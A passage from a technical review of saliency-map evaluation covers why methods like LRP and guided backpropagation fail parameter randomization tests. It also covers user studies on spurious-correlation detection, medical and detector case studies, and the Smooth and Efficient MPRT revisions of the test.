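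The theorem applies to infinitely long products, and it excludes matrices that approach a matrix with a column of zeros or two perpendicular columns. Sixt and colleagues also simulated finite products of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. With non-negative entries, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications, even when half of the entries were zero. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each filter only mixes neighboring positions.

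### Measuring the collapse

Sixt and colleagues also measured the collapse in trained networks. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two different random vectors in turn, sent each backward by the usual rule, and computed the cosine between the two signals at every layer on the way down. If the cosine approaches 1, nothing above the starting layer can change the map's direction. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence and applied it to 200 images with five random vectors each.

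| Method | Do the two signals become alike? |
|---|---|
| LRP α1β0, deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation backpropagation | yes |
| LRP α2β1, which also passes down some negative relevance | yes |
| LRP α5β4, which passes down more of it | less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps are noisier |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use directions estimated from data | yes |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | yes |
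| Gradient times input | no |
| DeepLIFT | no |

RectGrad is a stricter version of guided backpropagation that sets all but the largest backward signals to zero. The converging methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, except for LRP α5β4 on VGG-16. Similarity this high doesn't require a very deep network, since LRP α1β0 had a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 on a network with only six layers.

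The theorem doesn't cover every method in the table. Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad discard signals based on the signals' own values, so their backward pass isn't a fixed product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues say that these methods fail in a different way. They have no proof for PatternAttribution, only measurements with a single set of estimated directions.

The random-logit test compares the map for an image's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, the difference between the LRP α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" was visible only when magnified. The parameter randomization test divided the methods into the same two groups, on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For some methods, randomizing the last layer turned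 the whole map negative, which can happen when γ · r changes sign. The original map was therefore compared with both the new map and its inverse, and the higher similarity was kept. This raises the scores a little, but flipping every sign at once gives no information about where in the image the evidence is.

The random-logit test and the convergence measure leave the trained weights in place, so Binder and colleagues' objections about the learned layers, skip connections and strong activations that remain in randomized networks don't apply to either. Their objection about noise applies only to the low SSIM scores of the other methods. Class insensitivity is therefore stronger evidence against the methods that barely change than the randomization results that first drew attention to them.

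Sixt and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity to later layers went unnoticed for so long partly because the usual test images contain only one class of object. Few people ask for a map for a class that isn't in the image.

### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT also treats positive and negative contributions separately, but it avoids collapse because it mixes the two at each linear layer. A unit's positive relevance comes from positive relevance above it passing through positive weights and negative relevance passing through negative weights. Its negative relevance comes from positive relevance passing through negative weights and negative relevance passing through positive weights.

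Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing by letting positive relevance pass only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The altered method converged, and was among the fastest to do so. Since they changed only the mixing, the experiment is good evidence that the exchange between positive and negative relevance preserves the class information.

The composite version of LRP is a common but partial remedy. It uses a rule close to gradient times input in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, changing the upper layers does change its maps, but only by strengthening or weakening whole cells of the coarse grid that the last convolutional layer produces. The fine lines inside each cell stay the same. On ResNet-50, the composite rule still converges for the map as a whole, because the network has just one fully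 connected layer and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few 3 by 3 filters reach across the whole image.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, show that deep Taylor decomposition does not prove that LRP's positive rule is sound, although users of LRP often cite it as proof. The theory approximates each layer around a "root point", usually one where the relevance to be explained is zero, and users can choose this point with few restrictions. If the root points don't vary with small changes in the input, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If they do vary, users can justify any map by choosing suitable root points, so the theory permits a rule with the opposite result as readily as it permits the positive rule.

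### One theory for both families

Guided backpropagation and LRP produce similar maps, but neither the proof for guided backpropagation nor the proof about non-negative matrices covers both methods. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation. During the backward pass, these methods all delete terms that point away from the activations, so the backward signal at each layer resembles that layer's activations more closely than the gradient does. Zheng and colleagues call any rule with this property a negative filtering rule, and prove that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive rule of LRP all qualify.

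They measure the resemblance between the map and the image by cosine similarity. For one hidden layer, they prove the result about guided backpropagation again under the weaker assumption that the random weights have no preferred direction. The weights needn't follow a normal distribution. For deeper networks, they prove that a backward signal proportional to a layer's activations gives a better copy of the layer below than a signal of unrelated values. This proof assumes that the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other.

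The reason is easy to see if that length is 1. An active unit i has the activation wᵢ · x. If the backward signal equals the activations, the map is

R = Σᵢ (wᵢ · x) wᵢ, summed over the active units

This is the projection of x onto the directions of the active weights, and no other combination of these weights is better aligned with x. Each well-aligned layer therefore helps align the next one down, until the signal reaches the image. This process also works with random weights, which are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so randomizing the upper layers barely changes the map.

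Measurements on VGG-16 fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues started with the ordinary gradient and replaced it with one of the modified rules one layer at a time, starting from the top. The more layers they switched, the more closely the map resembled the image. A random network reproduced the image better than a trained one, whose weights are further from orthogonal. In the trained network, color disappeared in the lower layers and background in the higher ones.

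### Where the theories predict different results

Zheng and colleagues compared their account with earlier ones in three experiments. They say theirs made better predictions in each, but the evidence is weaker than they claim.

To challenge Nie and colleagues, they tried random weights from other distributions. Weights without a preferred direction gave copies about as good as those from normally distributed weights, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did significantly worse and distorted the colors. These results extend Nie and colleagues' theorem without contradicting it, because the theorem shows only that normal weights are sufficient. The poor result for uniform weights is a little surprising, because sums of many uniform numbers behave much like sums of normal ones.

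To challenge Sixt and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues deleted weights instead of randomizing them. They kept only 0.25 percent of the input neurons in fully connected layers, and only the first row and column of each filter in convolutional layers. The maps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues take this as a refutation because they read the older theory as saying that no change to the upper layers can affect the map. However, deleting nearly all the weights probably produces columns of zeros and columns at right angles to each other, which the theorem on non-negative matrices excludes, so the result is consistent with both theories.

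The last experiment tests Binder and colleagues' argument that maps persist because strong activations tend to stay dominant. Zheng and colleagues sent signals back from only the strongest 10 percent of a layer's activations, and then from only the weakest 10 percent that weren't zero. The two maps differed when the signals started from a low layer, but were practically the same when the signals started from a high layer. This is good evidence that strong activations aren't the reason these particular maps stay alike. But it doesn't favor alignment over the collapse to rank one, because a collapsed product also returns the same map from any starting point.

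The new theory's main advantage is that it explains both guided backpropagation and LRP. But for LRP α1β0, the matrix argument still explains more exactly why the map loses information about the class.

### Do the maps show what the network uses?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps represent "the input information used in decision-making", not scores for the parts of the input. If so, a map that barely changes under randomization is not a sign of failure, because a random network also takes in the image and the map shows what it takes in.

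The trouble is the word "used". Imagine two networks with the same lower layers, which detect a dog (h₁) and snow (h₂) in a photograph. They differ only in their last layer:

Network A: S(husky) = h₁

Network B: S(husky) = h₂

The same neurons are active in A and B, and they carry the same information about the image. A saliency map that doesn't depend on the last layer is therefore the same for both models, and shows both the dog and the snow. Information about both does reach the last layer, but A's output depends on the dog and B's on the snow, and a developer who draws a saliency map wants to know which one the model relies on.

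Sixt and Landgraf found this pattern in a real network. LRP α1β0 had done well in an earlier benchmark on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions such as what shape a certain object has. Its maps highlighted the object the question was about, which seemed to contradict the theory of collapse. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.47 percent accuracy and compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". They found no visible difference. When they changed the question instead, the maps highlighted other objects.

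This follows from the network's design. The network joins the question to every pair of positions in an 8 by 8 grid of image features before the layers that choose the answer, so the question affects which neurons are active and therefore the map. The answer enters only at the top layers, where the positive rule loses it. Zheng and colleagues' reading is accurate in that the maps show which part of the scene the question made relevant. But the maps don't show why the network answered "sphere", and they would look the same if they were computed for "cube".

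The disputed maps may also not show the information that matters most. They mainly emphasize outlines, but Sixt and colleagues cite research which found that image networks rely more on texture than on shape. For example, the networks classified a cat filled in with elephant skin as an elephant.

Zheng and colleagues tested their reading by treating the map as a new image and giving it to the network. Let A be the input to the last layer for the original image and v the weights for the chosen class, and mark the same quantities for the map with a star. Their score is

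KIS = 1 − |v\*A\* − vA|₁ / |vA|₁

where |·|₁ is the sum of absolute values and v and A are multiplied entry by entry. The score is 1 if the map leads the last layer to the same evidence as the image, and 0 if the evidence changes by as much as its original total. They used guided backpropagation on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The scores formed two clusters, and the network's predictions were more often right for images in the upper one.

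The score therefore indicates whether a sketch of the image is enough for the network's decision. It is weaker evidence about the map, because a guided backpropagation map is a filtered copy of the photograph, and many filtered copies would still be recognizable. To show that the map picks out the information behind a decision, one would have to compare it with the output of an edge filter or with a map from a random network.

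Their experiments with backdoors are more favorable to guided backpropagation. A backdoor is a trigger that an attacker plants during training so that any image containing it gets a certain label. The maps correctly highlighted the trigger for four types of attack. For two of them, the trigger alone was enough to reproduce the decision, while for the other two the network also needed the surrounding image. This is consistent with the theory, because training with a trigger can change the early layers that the map depends on, as can training on Yona and Greenfeld's constructed tasks.

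*Playing the network backward* gives another reason not to trust the persistent maps. It describes the backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output to the input, and compares two networks by the Hellinger distance between their distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. In the cascade, this distance rose as soon as the top layer was random, then leveled off close to its value for fully random networks. The pixel maps kept part of their structure to the end, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 for one version of LRP on a vision transformer. The backward calculation had therefore changed, but adding up the paths into one score per pixel hid the change. The paper concludes that "the map-level failure stands". The distance isn't a better explanation in itself, because it also responds to weight changes that don't affect the output.

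The alignment theory therefore justifies reading these maps as showing what the lower layers pass on, but not as explanations of a particular decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that guided backpropagation cannot by itself support strong claims about how a specific model reasons. This limitation matters in practice because developers often adapt a pretrained network to a new task by retraining only its last layers. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the LRP α1β0 map would then be the same before and after retraining, even if the network had learned to answer a different question.

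## Whether the test result predicts usefulness in practice

If randomization tests measure something that matters to users, people should do better with methods that pass than with methods that fail at tasks such as finding a fault in a network or disease in an X-ray. Several research teams have tried attribution methods on such tasks, often alongside the randomization test, and the two sets of results agree less than one might expect.

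### Four planted bugs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the maps from 15 attribution methods revealed four kinds of bugs planted in image classifiers. Two of the bugs were in the training data: backgrounds that gave away the label, and wrong labels. The third imitated a coding error that resets trained weights to random values. The fourth was giving a network images of a kind it had not trained on.

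For the background bug, they trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97 percent of empty skies and forests correctly, so it had learned the shortcut. They used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare each saliency map with two reference masks. The plain mask puts all the importance on the background. The weighted mask multiplies the plain one by the map that the same method produces for the background without an animal.

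| Method | SSIM with plain mask | SSIM with weighted mask | Ignores later layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 | no |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 | no |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 | yes |
| One version of LRP | 0.69 | 0.85 | yes |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 | yes |

Apart from PatternAttribution's low score on the plain mask, the methods that ignore the later layers found the background about as well as the others. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can reveal this bug. The weighted mask is weak evidence for that, because a program that only traced edges would draw the same bamboo with and without a dog in front of it, and would score well. The experiment lacks maps for the same pictures from a network that doesn't rely on the background.

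For the labeling bug, they flipped 10 percent of the training labels. They then compared the map for a mislabeled training image with the map for the same image from a network trained with the correct label. The two maps had an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer could hardly find the wrong labels this way, whether or not the method passes the randomization test.

It was also hard to tell by looking at the maps that an image was unfamiliar to the network. Adebayo and colleagues fed pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothing, although the rank correlation was close to zero. For guided backpropagation, the SSIM was 0.81 and the rank correlation was 0.51.

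Resetting the weights is the same procedure as the parameter randomization test, and largely the same methods failed it as in Sixt and colleagues' experiments. The test result therefore predicted success on one of the four bugs, and that bug repeats the test itself.

### What people relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 54 people, who played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the network's predicted breeds and the saliency maps. They rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

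| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Network that relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Network trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected the network with a random last layer and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. In these two cases, and in the one with wrong labels, they mostly gave the predictions as their reason, since they could see without a map that the network had misidentified a dog's breed. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that the task partly explains this, because people who know nothing about a subject can't check the predictions themselves.

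The maps mattered more for the network that relied on the background. With each of the three methods, most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Their ratings still varied widely, and some participants recommended the network.

The study can't show whether people do better with methods that pass the test, because it didn't include guided backpropagation or any other method that ignores later layers. But it does cast doubt on the most alarming example of a failure, a map that doesn't reveal that the network's last layer is random. The network's predictions already reveal that problem, so the map's failure does less harm than one might think. It would do more harm if the fault left the predictions looking normal.

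A little evidence from users suggests that a method can do poorly in randomization tests and still be of some use to people. LRP often does poorly in these tests, but Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier. The maps were of limited help in predicting the classifier's output on new images, and the experiment doesn't show whether a method that passes the tests would have helped more.

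### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

A network can rely on a shortcut that works on the test images, so its test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-ray.

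They built such networks for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds by adding a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the network's prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10 percent for every signal and class.

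This design includes the comparison that the earlier experiment lacked. The table gives the SSIM between a mask that marks only the tag and each method's map for the tagged image. A useful method should score high when the network relies on the tag and low when it doesn't.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
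| Hands, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation is best at finding a tag that the network uses, which Adebayo and colleagues note is contrary to previous findings. It also produces the most false alarms, because its maps highlight the tag even when the network ignores it. Guided backpropagation is therefore more likely than the gradient to mislead someone who sees only one map.

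A developer who can compare two networks can instead use the gap between the two rows. For guided backpropagation, the gap is 0.20 for hands, 0.13 for knees and 0.07 for dogs. For the gradient it is 0.09, 0.09 and −0.05, so on the dog pictures the gradient map looked slightly more like the tag when the network did not rely on it. Integrated gradients has about the same gap as guided backpropagation for hands and smaller gaps for knees and dogs. By this measure, guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail the randomization test, separates the two kinds of network at least as well as the gradient, which passes. The differences in SSIM are small, though, and a person might not notice them. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blurred background.

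All of this assumes that the developer has an image with the tag in it. To imitate a developer who doesn't, Adebayo and colleagues used images without the signal and compared the spurious network's maps with the normal network's. The SSIM was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. They consider a high value bad because the maps would give the developer no sign of a problem. But a low value doesn't reveal the problem either if maps from two normal networks differ just as much, as they often do with noisy methods. No method that explains one image at a time can highlight a tag that isn't in the image, whatever its result in the randomization test.

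Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate networks on the same scale of 1 to 5. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. Some saw results from SmoothGrad, the only attribution method in the study. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, or a ranking of the training images by their influence on the prediction. A control group saw only predictions.

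| Median rating of the spurious network | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Training images ranked by influence | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad, whose maps change when the network's weights are randomized, made people more doubtful, but they still did not reject the faulty network, even after a warning. Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it. A good result in the randomization test was therefore not enough to make a method effective in this task, although the study again had no group that used a method that fails the test.

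*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, argues that explanations often do carry information about a network's reliance on an unknown spurious signal, but in a form that people tend not to perceive. If so, software that compares maps might detect this reliance even when people miss it. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Bastings and colleagues, who found that the best attribution method depends on the task, the dataset and the kind of shortcut. That fits the earlier results with BERT, where the scores that failed to detect a random classifier were better at finding the important tokens.

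### Chest X-rays

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to show where in an image a disease is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods for this purpose on two public sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. They used four criteria:

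- **Localization:** how well the map matches the region marked as diseased.
- **Randomization:** whether the map changes when all the network's weights are random.
- **Repeatability:** whether two separately trained networks of the same design produce similar maps.
- **Reproducibility:** whether two networks of different designs, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, produce similar maps.

They measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks every pixel in the diseased region above every pixel outside it. For comparison, they averaged all the marked regions in the training and validation images into one mask and used it for every patient. This mask shows where the disease usually is but contains no information about the X-ray being tested.

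The original randomization test set no threshold for passing, so Arun and colleagues added one. They computed the average SSIM between maps from the trained network for 50 random pairs of different X-rays. A method passes if randomizing the network changes its maps at least as much as switching to another patient does.

| Method | Randomization, pneumothorax | Randomization, pneumonia | Locates disease better than the average mask? |
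|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | fail | pass | no |
| SmoothGrad | fail | pass | no |
| Integrated gradients | fail | fail | no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | fail | pass | no |
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | no |
| Guided backpropagation | pass | pass | no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | pass | pass | no |
| XRAI | fail | fail | yes, for both |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average mask, and it was also one of the two that failed the randomization test on both datasets. It builds on integrated gradients but adds whole regions of the image to the map instead of scoring single pixels. XRAI scored 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia, compared with 0.142 and 0.465 for the average mask. Networks trained to mark the disease did much better than any saliency map for pneumothorax (0.404) and somewhat better for pneumonia (0.596).

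On the pneumothorax images, the three methods that passed the test were about as good as the average mask, while four of the five that failed were significantly worse. Using the test to choose a method would have ruled out those four, so the table doesn't show that the test is useless for this purpose. But it would also have ruled out the best method, which was the fifth that failed.

In Arun and colleagues' study, guided backpropagation passes and the plain gradient fails on one dataset, the reverse of the usual result. This is partly because they judged the maps only after randomizing the whole network, including the early layers, which guided backpropagation does depend on. The threshold also differs between methods. If a method produces similar maps for all patients, its threshold is high, so it passes more easily.

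In a more practical version of the randomization test, Arun and colleagues also measured how well maps from random networks locate disease. XRAI failed the original test because its maps' SSIM stayed above the threshold, yet its maps located disease significantly better with the trained network on both datasets. Guided backpropagation's maps for pneumonia changed enough to pass, but they were no more accurate with the trained network than with the random one. SmoothGrad's maps located pneumonia better when the network was random. For judging whether maps are useful in practice, comparing their accuracy before and after randomization is more informative than comparing their appearance.

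Repeatability can conflict with the randomization test. Both use SSIM to compare maps, but a method needs similar maps to score well on repeatability and different maps to do well on the randomization test. XRAI was the most repeatable method on both datasets, with an SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, at 0.176 and 0.270. Drawing large, even regions helps a method on repeatability and hurts it on the randomization test, regardless of what the network has learned.

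A map can also explain the network correctly without locating the disease. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, since doctors use such tubes to treat one. But much of the tube may lie outside the marked region. If the network relies on the tube, a map that highlights it is faithful to the network but scores poorly. The results therefore show that these maps are poor tools for finding disease, but they don't show that the maps are wrong about the networks.

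Later studies of other X-rays reached similarly negative conclusions. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied four trustworthiness criteria to X-rays of the arm and hand and reached the conclusion in its title. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports on a 2022 study that compared seven methods with human experts on ten conditions and concluded that the maps may not be ready for use in hospitals.

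Clinicians' opinions don't follow the randomization test either. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation. They also cite one in which saliency maps, made by applying integrated gradients to images of the retina, gave clinicians no benefit over the network's prediction alone.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it, so a saliency map can explain either the label or the box's position. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the parameter randomization test on three detectors with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each method. They inspected the maps for 15 randomly chosen detections and awarded points if, for example, a map's texture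 changed or it no longer highlighted only the detected object.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The SmoothGrad versions got the same scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. This is partly because guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are the same there. EfficientDet-D0's high score is therefore a score for the plain gradient and does not show that a better detector fixes guided backpropagation. Faster R-CNN's low score comes partly from a checkerboard pattern that appears in its maps once the weights are random and also keeps the SSIM high.

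The practical lesson is to repeat the test for every new combination of method and network, as Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend. But their points only measure how a randomized detector's map looks, so they don't show whether anyone can use the trained detector's map.

### Larger and pretrained vision models

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, studied eleven image classifiers, from a DenseNet with 7 million parameters to a vision transformer with 303 million. They trained or fine-tuned each on two sets of chest X-rays and a set of cat and dog photographs, and made saliency maps with five methods. For each map, they took as many top-scoring pixels as there are pixels in the marked region and computed the share that fell inside it. Larger models did not consistently score higher, and the largest model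 was significantly better than the rest in only 11 of 90 comparisons between models of different sizes.

On the pet photographs, they also gave random weights to ten randomly chosen layers and measured how much the maps changed, as 1 minus the absolute correlation with the original maps. The table compares these changes with the localization scores for four of the five methods on two of the networks, to show whether the methods whose maps change most also locate the animal best. Feature permutation, the only one of these methods that doesn't use gradients, shuffles patches between images and measures how much the network's performance drops.

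| Method | ResNet-101: change | ResNet-101: inside animal | ViT-B/16: change | ViT-B/16: inside animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.411 | 0.69 | 0.313 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.348 | 0.80 | 0.350 |
| Gradient | 0.89 | 0.345 | 0.83 | 0.343 |
| Feature permutation | 0.93 | 0.309 | 0.93 | 0.338 |

Grad-CAM's maps changed least in all eight networks that Cedro and Chlebus randomized. Grad-CAM was the best of the five methods at finding the animal in a photograph in the six convolutional networks, but the worst in the two vision transformers. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to which method will locate an object. The animals cover 29.7 percent of the average photograph, so a random ranking of pixels would score about 0.30, and most of the methods scored only slightly higher.

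On pet images, the maps from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet changed almost completely under randomization, by 0.90 to 1.00 depending on the method, while the maps from the same network trained from scratch changed by 0.59 to 0.86. The pretrained network's maps also located the animals better with all five methods. On COVID-19 X-rays, however, pretraining made localization worse for three of the five methods. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining makes maps depend more on the learned weights without consistently making them more accurate. Their evidence is incomplete because they measured dependence on the weights only on the pet images.

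### A weather model

Attribution methods are also used outside image recognition. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps developers find out why a weather model made a bad forecast. The model is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points on the globe. The tool scores each weather variable at each place using integrated gradients or gradient times input.

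To check these scores, they randomized all the weights with five random seeds. They compared the trained model's map with a random model's map, two random models' maps with each other, and each kind of map with the input. They used Pearson correlation because most scores are almost zero, and these near-zero scores would have inflated the rank correlation, as the black pixels did in MNIST.

Maps from two random models resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's map. This control shows that the architecture gives random models something in common, and that training moves the map away from it. The maps had almost no spatial resemblance to the input, but variables with large input values tended to get large total scores, so the input still had some influence.

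Lucatelli and colleagues then replaced the highest-scoring inputs with their average values and measured how far the forecast moved. They did not replace the most recent value of the target variable at the target location, because the model copies it straight to the output and any ranking that put it first would have looked good. This moved the forecast more than removing inputs at random or by magnitude. The result held for 50 random forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors.

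This is the clearest case so far in which methods pass the randomization test and also do well on a test of what drives the output. It can't show that one result predicts the other, because both methods passed both tests, leaving no failing method for comparison. The team also didn't test whether the tool helps developers. In a forecast for Hurricane Laura that got the rainfall wrong, the scores suggested the model had relied on large-scale circulation instead of moisture and wind. The team presents this as a hypothesis for developers to test and says user studies would be valuable.

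### What a failure rules out

Methods that ignore a network's later layers can't show why the network scored one class above another, or whether retraining those layers fixed a fault. This narrower objection doesn't depend on a user study.

A method that fails the randomization test can still find a hospital tag or a background that the network has learned to use. Guided backpropagation did this about as well as methods that pass, and it also highlighted the backdoor triggers in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. XRAI's results show that a method can have a high similarity score after full randomization without being bad at locating disease.

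None of these studies had people use a passing method and a failing one on the same task, so there is no direct evidence that passing predicts success. To get some, researchers could ask users to detect a fault in the same networks, giving one group gradient maps and another guided backpropagation maps. The fault would have to be in the last layers only and leave the predictions on ordinary images unchanged. Under those conditions, the randomization test clearly predicts that the gradient group should do better, unless the noise in gradient maps also hides the fault from people.

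## Repairs to the test and methods built to pass it

Some researchers have tried to repair the parameter randomization test so that its results depend less on noise and on the choice of similarity measure. Others have redesigned attribution methods so that their maps change more when the model's weights are randomized.

### Smoothing the maps before comparing them

Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT), Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT. They had presented a first version of this work in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023).

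Smooth MPRT deals with noise, which lowers similarity scores and so makes a method look sensitive to the weights.

1. Make N copies of the image and add a little random noise to each.
2. Draw a map for every copy with the trained network, and average the N maps.
3. Randomize the network's layers one after another, starting at the input, and average the N maps again at each step.
4. Compare the two averages, for example by SSIM.

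If eⱼ is the trained network's map for copy j, êⱼ the randomized network's map and ρ the similarity measure, the result is

q = ρ((1/N) Σⱼ eⱼ, (1/N) Σⱼ êⱼ)

In the earlier case, a fixed pattern with variance s was hidden under noise with variance n, and the similarity was s / (s + n). If the noise differs from copy to copy, averaging N copies divides n by N. When n is nine times s, averaging 50 copies raises the similarity from 0.1 to about 0.85, so the noise no longer hides that the pattern never changes. Hedström and colleagues tried values of N up to 300 and recommend 50, because the results for gradient methods changed steeply up to that point and only slightly after it, although this means computing 50 times as many maps.

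Smooth MPRT averages maps over noisy copies of an image, which assumes that differences between the maps of nearly identical images are a nuisance and not part of the explanation. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps in the same way, so Smooth MPRT tests SmoothGrad even when the experimenter means to test the plain gradient. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the test blurs the distinction between the two methods.

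### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT needs only two maps per image, one from the trained network and one from the same network with every layer randomized. It doesn't compare them pixel by pixel. The experimenter divides the range of each map's scores into B bins, counts the share pᵦ of scores in each bin, and computes the entropy of these shares:

ξ(e) = −Σᵦ pᵦ log pᵦ

Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. The entropy is zero if all scores fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly over all of them. The test result is the relative rise in entropy after randomization:

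q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Suppose there are only four bins. The trained network's map has 90 percent of its scores in one bin and 10 percent in another, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the random network's map fills all four bins evenly, its entropy is 1.39 and q is about 3.3.

The formula is based on the idea that a random network is less certain about its output than a trained one, so a faithful map of it should carry less information and have higher entropy. But if randomization makes the output independent of the image, the correct map is completely flat and has an entropy of zero. *Playing the network backward* reports such a case on a fully randomized ResNet-50, where LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide groups of pixels and observe the output, returned constant maps because no group made a difference any more. The paper counts a constant map as having similarity 0 to the original,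 which is a good result, while Efficient MPRT would give the same map −1, the lowest possible score.

The histogram also doesn't record where the scores are. If a map highlights the dog before randomization and an equally large patch of snow afterward, with the same scores, the entropy is unchanged and q is zero. So the test can miss a complete change in the explanation, which the original test was meant to detect.

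### How the ranking moved

Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, and on small networks with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They added a control that assigns random scores. The ranking under Efficient MPRT differed considerably from that under the original test, and no method ranked first on every network. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of Adebayo and colleagues' result.

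The theory of guided backpropagation suggests that the method may do well on the new test because it copies the input when the network is random. On a trained network, its map leaves out much of the background, so many scores are close to zero. On a random network, the map reproduces the whole photograph, and the scores probably spread over more bins.

The random control consistently did worse under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, which is an improvement, but it didn't always come last. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of LRP each scored slightly below it in some settings. Random maps are about equally complex before and after the model is randomized, so their q is close to zero. A method that ranks lower must have produced maps that became simpler or hardly changed in complexity.

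Hedström and colleagues measured how reliable the tests are by disturbing the images or the weights. Small disturbances should leave the scores and the ranking of methods about the same, and large ones should change them. A perfect test would have a reliability of 1. They report results for four groups of attribution methods on each network, and the averages are as follows.

| Average reliability | MNIST and Fashion MNIST | ImageNet |
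|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Smooth MPRT | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Efficient MPRT | 0.67 | 0.62 |

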